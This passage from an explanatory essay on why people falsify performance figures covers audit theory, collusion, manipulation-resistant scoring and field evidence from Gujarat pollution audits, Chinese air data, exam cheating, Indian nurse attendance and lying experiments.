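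This kind of falsification deceives nobody, because the chief knows that a report of 3 means 2. The effort it wastes is worth less than the money he saves. The saving depends on large lies taking disproportionately more effort than small ones. If every unit of exaggeration took the same effort, the extra effort of lying for the easy squad would exactly offset the extra payment it collected, and the chief would gain nothing.

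Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, consider managers who both influence a company's profits and report them. Their pay has to rise with reported profits to make them work, but then they gain from a higher report whether or not it is true. Crocker and Slemrod conclude that no contract based only on reported profits can secure both the highest profits and honest reports, so an efficient contract has to tolerate some manipulation. This result doesn't cover an owner who has another source of information.

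### Which reports to audit

Audits can reveal whether a report is true, but auditing every report is expensive. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm that raises money from an investor and is the only one who knows its earnings unless someone pays for an audit, which always reveals the truth. He showed that the firm should owe a fixed sum, and that it should be audited only when it reports earnings below a certain level. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on reported earnings, because the firm would always report whichever figure led to the smallest payment. Townsend's contract resembles an ordinary loan, in which the lender examines the books only if the borrower defaults.

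A firm that owes money gains by reporting a low figure, whereas the squad gains by reporting a high one, so by the same logic the police chief should audit high figures. If the target is a threshold, the chief should concentrate on reports that just reach it.

Townsend criticised his own contract with an example in which auditing low reports at random was better than auditing all of them, because the threat of an audit can be enough to keep the firm honest. Suppose a firm would save 30 by falsely claiming a bad year, but an audit would cancel the saving and fine it 60. If the investor audits one low report in three, a lie has a two-thirds chance of gaining 30 and a one-third chance of losing 60, so on average it gains nothing. The investor then gets honest reports for a third of the cost of auditing every low one.

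In 1989 the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended the case for random audits to a government that redistributes income among taxpayers and can check their incomes at a cost. They found that in very general circumstances the government should also reward taxpayers whom it audits and finds to be honest. It can fund the rewards by treating unaudited people who report low incomes a little less generously. Honest people get that money back on average through the rewards, but liars never collect one, so they gain less by lying.

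All these schemes assume the principal will carry out the audits he promised. If the threat of audits works, everyone reports honestly and the audits find nothing, so he is tempted to skip them and save the money. Once agents expect this, the threat stops working. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) propose that the government hand control of tax audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. In their model, this achieves as much as a government that could commit itself fully, and more than one that based its promises on the same totals but kept control of the audits.

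Limited staff also constrain audits. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024), a principal divides a good among people who all want as much as possible, but the principal can audit only some of them. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with allocations that differ from what the principal would ideally give each person. A police chief who checks more records and cuts the rate of pay is using a similar combination.

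### Keeping the inspector honest

So far we have assumed that the auditor reports what he finds. Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* places a supervisor between the principal and the agent. The agent's work may be easy or hard, and the supervisor sometimes obtains proof of which it is. He can hide this proof but can't forge it. If the work is easy, the agent wants the proof hidden, because the principal would pay him less for the same output if she saw it. The agent may therefore bribe the supervisor to say he found nothing.

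Tirole showed that the principal loses nothing by using only contracts in which the supervisor earns at least as much from revealing proof as the agent would pay him to hide it. The principal can also lower the bribe the agent would pay by giving the agent less to gain from secrecy, but this usually weakens the agent's incentive to work. Honest supervision therefore costs more than the supervisor's salary. The result assumes that the agent and supervisor can trust each other to keep a secret bargain. If they can't, or if bribes are risky to pay, a smaller reward is enough.

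The squad would pay an inspector up to 40 to keep quiet about each false point he finds, because that is what the punishment would cost it. The chief must therefore offer him at least 40 for reporting each one. At the original rate of 10, the squad falsifies 6 points and the inspector finds 0.6 on average, so the rewards cost the chief 24. If the punishment were a fine, the chief could pay the rewards out of it, but a suspension raises no money.

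If the checks stop all falsification, the inspector finds no fraud and the promised rewards never have to be paid. But an inspector rewarded only for finding fraud may start to invent it. Tirole excluded this danger by assuming that evidence can't be forged.

Collusion is more likely when the people being inspected choose and pay the inspector, as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat did with their pollution auditors. A reward is also less likely to work on a supervisor who benefits from the false figures, as Atlanta's senior school officials did. Such cases need a supervisor whose own record doesn't depend on the figures.

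### Large penalties and rare audits

In the squad model only the product pφ matters, so the chief could apparently save money by cutting p from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent and raising φ from 40 to 4,000. Becker's theory of punishment suggests the same approach. Townsend noted that if the agent's fear of losing everything had no limit, the principal could make random audits almost as rare as it liked, but could never stop them completely.

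Real agents have a limited amount to lose. If the worst that can happen to the squad is dismissal, which would cost it 400 in future earnings, p must be at least 1 per cent for the expected penalty to reach 4. Raising the official penalty to 4,000 would not lower that minimum.

Auditors also make mistakes. Scotchmer and Slemrod (1988), in *Randomness in Tax Enforcement*, point out that an auditor's assessment of taxable income is partly random, because the details of the tax code are unclear and auditors' judgements vary. Police classifications have the same problem. An honest officer may record a scratch from a thrown telephone as a minor assault, and an auditor may call this falsification. The officer could survive a punishment of 40, but one of 4,000 would ruin him. Although such mistakes would be a hundred times rarer with the larger punishment, people who dislike risk would demand higher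 pay to take the job, or refuse it.

Someone must also be willing to impose the penalty. The Soviet crackdown on false output reports in 1946–47 brought severe sentences but faded within months. If judges or managers think a punishment is too harsh for the offense, they may look for reasons not to convict, which lowers p, or choose a milder punishment, which lowers φ.

Harsh penalties also make corruption harder to prevent. With the penalty φ at 4,000, the squad would pay an inspector up to 4,000 to ignore a single false point, and the chief would have to match that to keep the inspector honest.

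An agent who already faces the maximum penalty has no further reason to stop falsifying reports, and Volkswagen's mounting fines may have had a similar effect on its supervisors. If the penalty rises with each false entry and falls for an agent who confesses, the agent still has some reason to stop. But the penalty must then start below the maximum, so the principal has to audit more often.

Penalties can still help, but these objections mean that a principal can't replace most of his audits with threats, because the threats lose force as he relies on them more.

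### When some agents cheat more easily

If every squad falsified the same number of points, the chief could subtract that number from each report and compare the results. But suppose one squad has k = 1 and another, whose records are harder to corrupt, has k = 3. At a rate of 10, the first adds 6 false points and the second adds 2. If the first squad has 5 real points and the second has 6, they report 11 and 8. A chief who promoted the captain with the higher figure would promote the one whose squad had fewer real points.

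Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how heavily a principal should rely on such an indicator. They assume that he sets the reward y by the rule

y = βx + β₀

where x is the indicator and β (beta) is the weight he gives it. An agent's x is its honest level plus some manipulation, which grows with β and with the agent's gaming ability. The principal wants y to be as close as possible to the honest level, measured by the average squared error.

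In their main example, honest levels and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. Before anyone has a reason to manipulate, each extra point on the indicator corresponds to one extra honest point, so a naive principal sets β at 1. Agents then start to manipulate. The best prediction from the new data gives each point a weight of

1/(1 + β²)

which is 0.5 when β is 1. If he lowers β to 0.5, agents manipulate less and the data support a weight of 0.8. If he raises it to 0.8, they manipulate more and the best weight falls to 0.61. These adjustments eventually settle at about 0.68, where the weight he uses matches the weight the data support.

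The best weight is lower still, about 0.59. At 0.68 the principal is already making the best use of the data he has, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm, while it reduces manipulation and makes the data more accurate. If honest levels have a variance of 1, the average squared error is 0.29 at the best weight and 0.32 at 0.68. At a weight of 1, the error is 1, no better than ignoring the indicator, even after a correction for the average amount of manipulation.

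Most of the gain here comes from noticing that people have changed their behaviour, and commitment adds only a little. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can add much more when the agents who would score low if they reported honestly are the best at gaming, which might be true of sellers who buy fake reviews for bad products.

It is difficult for the principal to commit to a weight of 0.59, because at that weight the data become good enough to justify 0.74. If agents expect the principal to raise the weight, they will go back to manipulating. Competition makes commitment harder, because a college that gave admission tests less weight than the data justified would lose out to its rivals and barely change how much pupils studied to the test.

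The result assumes that agents differ in gaming ability, that manipulation produces nothing useful, and that the principal wants only to identify honest levels. The police chief also wants more burglaries solved, which is a reason to give the indicator more weight. An employer may value gaming ability if people who can raise a test score quickly also learn quickly at work. *Muddled Information* (2019), a related paper by Frankel and Kartik, finds that higher stakes make an indicator more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the honest level.

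A principal with several indicators should discount most heavily those that are easiest to manipulate. Recorded homicides, for example, should count for more than recorded thefts in a comparison of police figures over time.

### Scores that reward improvement

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study how a principal should weight the scores it observes to encourage useful work. Their example is a teacher who grades pupils on a test and homework. A pupil has limited time and can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. The teacher sees only the two scores.

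Suppose an hour of study adds 2 units to both a pupil's test score and homework score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score alone. Cheating is the quickest way to raise only the test score, and copying is the quickest way to raise only the homework score. But matching one hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so studying is the quickest way to raise both scores together.

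If each unit is worth one mark and the teacher weights the scores equally, an hour of study adds 2 to the final grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If only the test counts, study still adds 2 but cheating adds 3. In this simple case, pupils will study as long as each score makes up between a third and two thirds of the grade.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a principal can't induce any of a desired kind of effort if the agent can replace it with less effort of other kinds without lowering any score. If no such replacement exists, some weighting of the scores will make the desired effort the agent's best choice. The principal never needs a more complicated rule than a weighted sum, provided that better scores never lower the result. If cheating and copying contributed 5 units an hour instead of 3, pupils could replace an hour of study with 48 minutes of cheating and copying,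 and no weighting would make them study.

This partly answers Ridgway's doubt about using many measures. Several indicators can help if useful work raises all of them while each trick raises only one, but the principal has to choose the weights, and to do that well he must know how much each activity raises each score. Pupils must also know the weights and respond to them sensibly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers agents who may not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect it. Kleinberg and Raghavan advise against keeping the rule secret, because people can learn about it from past decisions and insiders will learn sooner than outsiders.

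Their method works less well when one act of falsification can raise every score. Suppose a pupil can alter the teacher's gradebook, and an hour spent doing so adds 3 units to each of two scores. Forty minutes of altering it would raise the scores as much as an hour of study, so no choice of weights on those two scores would make the pupil study. The teacher would need a third score that improves with study and can't be changed from the gradebook, such as an exam that someone else sets, marks and records.

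## What independent measurement revealed and changed

When a government introduces an independent measure in some places before others, researchers can compare its results with agents' own figures. Central marking of New York's Regents exams allowed this comparison and ended the score inflation. It is harder to establish whether the outcome also improves, because accurate figures help only if someone acts on them.

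### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system's formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report. But factories paid on average about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study. Some auditors probably never took the readings they reported.

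Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, in which they picked each plant's auditor at random and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

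Late in the second year, engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants had no warning that this might happen. The table compares the two sets of readings. Its first two rows are approximate because they come from the study's regression estimates.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants within the limit, old system | 85% | 56% |
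| All pollutants within the limit, new system | 67% | 62% |
| Soot and dust just under the limit, old system | 73% | 19% |
| Soot and dust just under the limit, new system | 39% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The engineers' readings were widely scattered, and 59 per cent of those for soot and dust exceeded the limit, compared with 7 per cent of the auditors'. This rules out the innocent explanation for the bunching in the old system, that factories saved money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the engineers found, presumably because it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure the smoke, even at a clean plant.

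The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution at the plants where they didn't depend on the factory for their fee, so the improvement didn't come from the new system attracting more honest firms. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped in the new system just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered.

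Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. But the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

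Both results make sense if the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, as the survey suggests. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so an honest audit posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit. The size of the average fall is less certain, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of it. Reducing their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think these plants' readings were genuine.

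Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors they check. The regulator would then face Tirole's problem of keeping a supervisor honest with the engineers as well as the auditors.

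### Blue-sky days in China

In the 2000s, Chinese cities reported their own air quality to the central government, which counted a day as a "blue sky day" if the city's air pollution index was 100 or less. According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, a study of 37 large cities, a city needed at least 80 per cent blue sky days from 2003, and 85 per cent from 2007, to qualify as a "national environmental protection model city". A city with 290 blue sky days in 2005 would have missed the award by two days, so its officials would have had a strong reason to report a reading of 102 as 99.

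*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) looked for bunching in daily air pollution figures from 2001 to 2010 and found a sudden break at the cutoff for blue sky days in about half of the cities. Suspicious reports were more common on days when manipulation was hardest to detect. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that Beijing officials manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of the blue sky days they reported each year.

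These methods detect only falsification that moves a reading across the cutoff. If officials lowered every reading above 200 by a third, the figures would be badly wrong, but there would be no break at 100. Automatic monitors made a broader check possible. China introduced them in 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

Automation dates varied between cities. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after automation. Installing a new monitor does not make a city's air dirtier, so a sudden jump in the readings should reflect the change in measurement. Reported concentrations of PM10, the small particles that officials in Xi'an later tried to hide, rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher.

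Some of this increase may come from honest differences between the old and new equipment rather than falsification. According to the working-paper version of *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, under-reporting had been greater in poorer and more polluted cities. That fits deliberate manipulation, since officials in polluted cities had more to hide, but poorer cities may also have had worse instruments. The break at the blue-sky cutoff is better evidence of intent, because faulty equipment wouldn't favour readings just under 100.

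The jump is evidence about the data, not about whether the air later became cleaner. But accurate readings did change residents' behavior. Online searches for face masks and air filters, which predict purchases well, rose after automation. People had apparently been protecting themselves too little because they believed the old figures. Automation didn't end tampering, as the cotton in Xi'an's samplers showed in 2016.

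### Computers in the exam room

In Indonesia, where national exams helped determine which school a pupil could go to next, teachers and pupils often shared answers. When one mother reported that her child's teacher encouraged cheating, other parents called the mother a disgrace to the school, according to *How Computers Helped Indonesia Move From a Cheating Culture to a Learning* (2020), by the Indonesian research institute SMERU. Pupils, teachers and officials all benefited from high marks, so nobody close to the exam had much reason to stop the cheating.

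The government began moving the exams onto computers in 2015. Schools switched in different years up to 2019, which allowed Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues to estimate the effect in *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*. Average school scores fell by 0.4 standard deviations after the switch, and fell further in schools where earlier answers had shown signs of cheating. Scores recovered within two years.

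Berkhout and colleagues interpret the recovery as real learning, because pupils who can't copy have more reason to study and their teachers more reason to teach. But pupils may have done badly at first because they weren't used to taking exams on a computer, then improved with practice. This would explain the fall and the recovery, but it doesn't readily explain why scores fell further at suspicious schools, unless those schools also had less experience with computers. Schools may also have found new ways to cheat. A separate test, given in the same form before and after the switch, would help settle the question. Without one, the Indonesian results are encouraging but only indirect evidence that children learned more.

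The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh has tested more than six million pupils a year since 2011. Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, gave some of these pupils the same questions under independent supervision and found that the official results showed about twice the real level of achievement. Within the same schools, the gap was smaller in grades where pupils had different versions of the test and outsiders marked it.

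Singh also studied a trial of about 2,400 schools in another state, Andhra Pradesh. In two thirds of the schools, a visiting official brought tablets for the test. Pupils in the rest took it on paper, supervised by their own teachers, and markers graded the answers centrally, according to the trial's registration, *Using tablet-based testing to reduce cheating in large-scale student assessments* (2020). Some pupils from both groups then took a paper test with outside supervisors.

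*Improving administrative data at scale*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, reports that scores on the original paper tests were 16 to 20 percentage points higher than on the supervised retest, while tablet scores were close to the retest scores. Central marking had worked in New York but didn't prevent inflated scores in Andhra Pradesh. The likely reason is that New York's teachers raised scores while marking, whereas pupils in Andhra Pradesh had help during the test, which an independent marker can't correct for. The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tablets themselves, because the official who brought them may also have discouraged cheating.

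Scores were inflated even though little depended on them. Singh (2020) stresses in *Myths of Official Measurement* that ordinary school tests can be unreliable even without strong incentives. Lowering the stakes, a remedy Campbell's law might suggest, would therefore not have been enough.

Neither Indian study shows that children learned more. In Madhya Pradesh, the official results seem to have changed very little in schools. According to the abstract of a talk also called *Myths of Official Measurement*, a comparison of schools just above and just below the cutoffs between official grades found little evidence that the results had made schools more accountable. With accurate scores, the government in Andhra Pradesh would at least know how many children need help, but it would still have to help them.

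### Nurses and the time clock

In the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, also in India, monitoring worked for about six months and then failed. Government health posts there were closed 56 per cent of the time in 2003, usually because the nurse had not come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an attempt by the district government and Seva Mandir, a local charity, to improve attendance.

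Seva Mandir installed machines that stamped the date and time, and nurses had to use them three times on each monitored day. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for every absence. If she did so in a second month, the government would suspend her. In the main experiment, Seva Mandir monitored 33 randomly chosen health posts with one nurse each on Mondays, when all nurses were supposed to be at their posts. Another 39 posts served as a comparison. Field workers also made unannounced visits to both groups to measure attendance independently of the machines.

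On Mondays between May and October 2006, the field workers found 59 per cent of the monitored nurses at work, compared with 30 per cent of the others. From November to the following June, the figure was 43 per cent in both groups. The exact size of the early improvement is uncertain because the first figures come from only 146 visits, and visits to the comparison posts began in September. Attendance among monitored nurses continued to fall, and by July 2007 only about a quarter were at work on Mondays.

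The official records showed more "exempt days", when a nurse claimed to be at a meeting or working in the villages, and more days when her machine was out of order, but no increase in unexcused absences. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Nurses couldn't have claimed so many exempt days without help from the health officials above them, whose job was to check these claims. Banerjee and colleagues found that the number of meetings hadn't increased and that the extra exemptions were for activities such as surveys, which nobody could easily verify.

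The falsification had moved to a later step in the measurement. The machine still accurately recorded that a nurse hadn't stamped, but an official could reclassify the missing stamp as an excused absence. Seva Mandir sent graphs of the growing number of exempt days to the district's chief medical officer, who was under pressure from the nurses to drop the scheme. The head of the district had proposed the scheme, so the health officials couldn't openly refuse it. By excusing absences, they could appear to obey him while sparing the nurses.

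J-PAL's summary, *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, concludes that such schemes quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over the incentives. One district is too little evidence for that conclusion. Strict monitoring and attendance pay had halved teacher absence in Seva Mandir's own schools and raised pupils' test scores by 0.2 standard deviations. Seva Mandir wanted the teachers to come to work because it employed them, whereas the health officials in Udaipur gained little from better attendance and had to deal with the nurses' complaints.

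The scheme improved nurses' attendance for a time, but even then it had no clear effect on the number of patients, and there is no sign that it improved health care. Field workers who found a post open saw fewer than one patient there on average. People may have given up on the government service, or needed longer than six months to notice the change. They may also have disliked what the nurses offered, since many suspected the nurses were interested only in sterilising people.

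### Checking growth from space

A whole country's output is hard to inspect directly, but economists can estimate its growth from satellite images of lights at night, which usually become brighter as an economy grows. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil combined night lights with official growth figures. They found that for countries with poor national accounts, the best estimate gives roughly equal weight to official growth and the growth predicted from lights. They were mainly trying to correct for unreliable statistics, whether or not anyone had falsified them.

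Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for exaggeration by comparing how much official GDP growth accompanies a given increase in light under different kinds of government. Suppose a 10 per cent increase in light usually goes with 3 per cent growth in democracies. If autocracies report 4 per cent for the same increase, either light has a different relationship to output there or their governments are adding about a third to their growth figures.

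Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a country reporting 6 per cent growth would really have grown by about 4.4 per cent. After ten years at those rates, official output would be 79 per cent higher, but real output only 54 per cent higher.

The main objection is that autocracies and democracies may emit different amounts of light for the same economic output. A new oil field, an office and a farm can add the same value to output while emitting very different amounts of light. Autocracies may also be at a different stage of bringing electricity to villages. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), Martinez reports that economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification don't explain the gap. But he could only control for differences he could measure.

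His better evidence is the timing of the gap, which is larger when governments have more reason to exaggerate, including in years of low growth and before elections, and when they face fewer constraints. A critic who attributes the gap to oil or electrification would have to explain why their effect changes with the political calendar. Some explanations other than exaggeration remain possible. For example, a government might spend heavily before an election on things that raise output without adding much light.

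The 35 per cent figure is an average and can't prove that any particular government lied. It also measures how much more dictatorships exaggerate than democracies, so it would miss any exaggeration common to both. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* argues that all governments want to exaggerate growth but that strong democracies have checks against it. At the opposite extreme, the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because their results were unwelcome.

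As far as these studies show, satellite data hasn't made governments report more honestly. It gives outsiders a second estimate, which is useful to a lender or historian even if the official figure stays the same. Night-time light is hard to falsify partly because no official's career depends on it. If a government began to promote governors for brighter provinces, the governors could leave more lights on.

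### What stays unmeasured

An independent measure can be accurate and still cover too little. In Gujarat, roughly three plants in ten submitted no audit in a given year, and pollution fell less among those that did. Duflo and colleagues think that, under the old system, especially dirty plants tended not to submit one.

Agents may also move the problem to where nobody measures it. A factory could make its waste water look cleaner by diluting it, so Duflo and colleagues checked the volume and found it hadn't changed. The lower concentrations therefore meant that the water carried less pollution. But the survey covered only certain pollutants from particular outlets, and wouldn't have detected a plant that dumped waste elsewhere.

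Displacement isn't inevitable. In the first months, the nurses in Udaipur who were monitored on Mondays were also 23 percentage points more likely than the comparison nurses to be at work on other days, when they could have taken more time off to make up for working on Mondays. Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure how well the nurses treated patients, so they couldn't tell whether care became better or worse.

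Chinese cities seem to have postponed some of their pollution until after their annual political meetings, which last about five days. Business in Vancouver reported on an analysis of official air quality readings from 189 cities between December 2013 and March 2016. The pollution index was 4.8 per cent below its usual level for the season during the meetings, but it rebounded in the five days afterwards. If the readings were accurate, residents and delegates breathed cleaner air during the meetings. An inspector who looked only at those days would have credited the city with an improvement, when some of the pollution had probably been delayed. Monitoring throughout the winter would reveal the delay, but it wouldn't detect a factory that had moved its production to a town without a monitor.

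## When falsifying cost less than improving

Independent measurement is one of several conditions that affect whether an agent improves the outcome or falsifies the indicator. The table compares thirteen cases on six of these conditions. Some entries are rough judgements, particularly on target tension and expected penalties, because few records show what people thought they could achieve or how they judged their chances of being caught.

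| Case | Target tension | Who controlled the record | Independent measure | Threshold reward | Superiors' interest | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | High for the cars it wanted to sell | Volkswagen, through the car's software | None on the road until 2014 | Yes | Supervisors approved the fraud | Heavy fines, but discovery seemed unlikely |
| Xi'an monitors | High during winter smog | Officials with a key | Nearby stations | Unclear | Director wanted lower readings | Prison, and easy to detect |
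| Chicago tests | High for weak classes | School staff | None until 2002 | Yes | Schools risked probation | Very low |
| Atlanta tests | High | School staff | None in regular use | Yes | Took credit for rising scores | Low until the state investigated |
| New York exams | A few marks, after the exam | Pupils' own teachers | None until central marking | Yes | Unclear | Probably low |
| Phoenix waiting times | Extreme | Schedulers | None in regular use | Yes | Director cited the figures in her self-assessment | Low despite many warnings |
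| English waiting times | Low at first, then rising | Hospitals | Few checks on individual waits | Yes | Managers' jobs were at risk | Unclear |
| New York police | Rising as crime fell | Officers and supervisors | Victim survey, medical examiner | No | Commanders answered for the figures | Uncertain |
| Washington police | Unclear | Officers and supervisors | Hospital and gunshot data | No | Disputed | Low while nobody read the logs |
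| Soviet enterprises | Often high | Managers | Buyers, who often colluded | Yes | Shared the credit | Usually low |
| Great Leap harvests | Extreme | Local officials | Almost none | No | Wanted record harvests | Higher for honesty than for lying |
| Gujarat audits, old system | High for dirty plants | Auditors whom the factories paid | None in regular use | Yes | Factories wanted low readings | Loss of certificate, on paper |
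| Udaipur nurses | Moderate | Time clock, then health officials | Field workers' visits | Yes | Little interest in attendance | Lost pay, unless officials excused the absence |

In every case, the agent or an ally could alter some step in the measurement. Falsifying a figure requires such access almost by definition, but access alone doesn't explain why these agents falsified theirs. English hospitals also kept their own waiting lists, and they seem to have shortened the longest waits mainly by treating more people.

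Low expected penalties are almost as common. The clearest exception is Xi'an, where anyone could compare a blocked monitor's readings with those of its neighbours. The officials either misjudged the risk or feared their director more than getting caught. An agent acts on the penalty it expects, even when that expectation is badly wrong.

Nine of the thirteen cases had a threshold target. The police commanders and the Chinese officials had no fixed threshold, but they were under pressure to beat last year's figure or a rival's claim.

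In most cases, superiors also gained from good figures, which partly explains why the penalties for falsifying them were low. Counting the superiors' gains and the low penalties as separate evidence would therefore make the pattern look stronger than it is.

### Where targets produced real improvement

English hospitals worked under most of the same conditions, but at first they could meet the target honestly. In Gujarat, the dirty plants needed to cut pollution by just as much under the new audit system as under the old one, but they no longer chose or paid their auditors, and average pollution fell. These two cases suggest that a target can work if agents can reach it honestly, or if they can't easily alter the record and someone acts on what it shows. The English evidence is weaker because nobody checked individual waits against medical records.

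Comparisons within a single case are more informative than comparisons between, say, a Soviet factory and an American school, because more of the circumstances stay the same. The best ones concern who controls the record. In New York's 2012 pilot of central marking, and among the Gujarat audit firms that worked under both systems, reporting became more honest where schools and factories lost control of the figures.

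The evidence on target tension is good but less direct. When Chicago raised the stakes, cheating rose in weak classes but not in strong ones, and English hospitals removed more people from their waiting lists when more patients were close to the waiting-time limit. But nobody assigned hard and easy targets at random. The evidence on penalties is weaker still. The Soviet courts punished many managers in the crackdown of 1946–47, but nobody has measured how much less the others lied as a result.

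### Why most agents stayed honest

Researchers find less falsification than we would expect under these conditions. Chicago's teachers ran almost no risk of punishment in the 1990s, yet Jacob and Levitt detected cheating in only about one classroom in twenty each year. Their method misses moderate cheating, and teachers of strong classes had little to gain. But even if the true share was three times as high, most teachers did not use an easy way to raise their students' scores.

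A likely reason is lying cost, the psychological burden of falsifying. In the squad model, it would add to the burden of each false point or to the fixed cost of starting to falsify.

Economists study people's reluctance to lie by removing other reasons to be honest. In a common experiment, participants roll a die in private and are paid more for reporting higher numbers. A person who cared only about money would always report the highest number. The experimenters can't identify individual liars, but they know how often each number should come up in a large group.

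*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, honest people would earn about 50 cents on average, and people who always lied for the most money would earn the full dollar. Participants actually averaged 62 cents, so they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Higher stakes made almost no difference, but the most anyone could gain by lying was about $50, so these results may not apply to a manager who could lose a job or a large bonus.

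*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) estimated that about half of participants lied in each of three types of experiment, which were die-roll tasks, games where one player could mislead another, and puzzle tests that people marked themselves. It estimated that only 30 per cent lied in coin-flip tasks. The die-roll estimate is an upper limit because it is based on people who rolled the lowest number and had the most to gain from lying.

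Similar shares of people lied about dice and about puzzles, but the lies about dice were bigger. Anyone can roll a six, but in 91 per cent of the puzzle tests nobody actually solved every puzzle, so a perfect score would have looked suspicious. Gerlach and colleagues also found more dishonesty where rewards were larger.

Data Colada's *Meaningless Means #3* (2023), a post on a blog about research methods, objects that such averages depend on which experiments researchers happened to run. Gerlach and colleagues' data include 48 versions of a study in which people could lie to win a chocolate. Counting that study once would raise the coin-flip figure from 30 to 35 per cent. After correcting some errors that the post identified, Gerlach and colleagues estimated 30 per cent for coin flips and 50 per cent for dice. The objection is a good reason not to apply either figure to a police force, but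 the data still show that many people lie when they safely can and many don't.

### Being honest and looking honest

Psychologists and economists disagree about why people give up the money. According to the self-image account, people cheat only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. On the reputation account, they care what others will think of them, even when nobody can prove they lied. On the norms account, they lie more if they believe lying is common.

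Abeler and colleagues tested these ideas in new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one experiment, participants privately drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the researchers raised the share of winning draws from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points. The lie was the same in both cases, so a dislike of the lie itself would not explain the increase.

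Reputation can explain the difference. Suppose 100 people draw and 20 of the losers claim to have won. If 10 people won, 20 of the 30 claims are false, so anyone who claims a win is probably lying. If 60 people won, only 20 of the 80 claims are false, and a liar looks much less suspicious.

In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could see who had lied. They used an anonymous procedure to reassure participants that lying would have no consequences for them, but people still lied less than when nobody could see the draw. Reputation can't be the whole explanation, because if people cared only about looking honest, they would often all make the same report, which never happens in practice. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Their tests don't show whether the wish to be honest comes from self-image, morality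 or religion.

Changing participants' beliefs about what others would report had no significant effect. This is evidence against the norms account, but it may not apply to institutions. The participants formed beliefs about strangers after reading a short description, whereas New York's teachers learned their departments' customs over years.

These motives may help explain why people often falsify at steps that leave room for doubt. A scheduler in Phoenix who offered a veteran a free slot and recorded it as the date he wanted could tell herself that he had agreed to it. A police officer who records a borderline felony as a minor assault can defend the choice to himself and to an auditor. Neither has to make up an entire record. Vague definitions may therefore make staff less reluctant to lie, as well as less likely to be punished for it.

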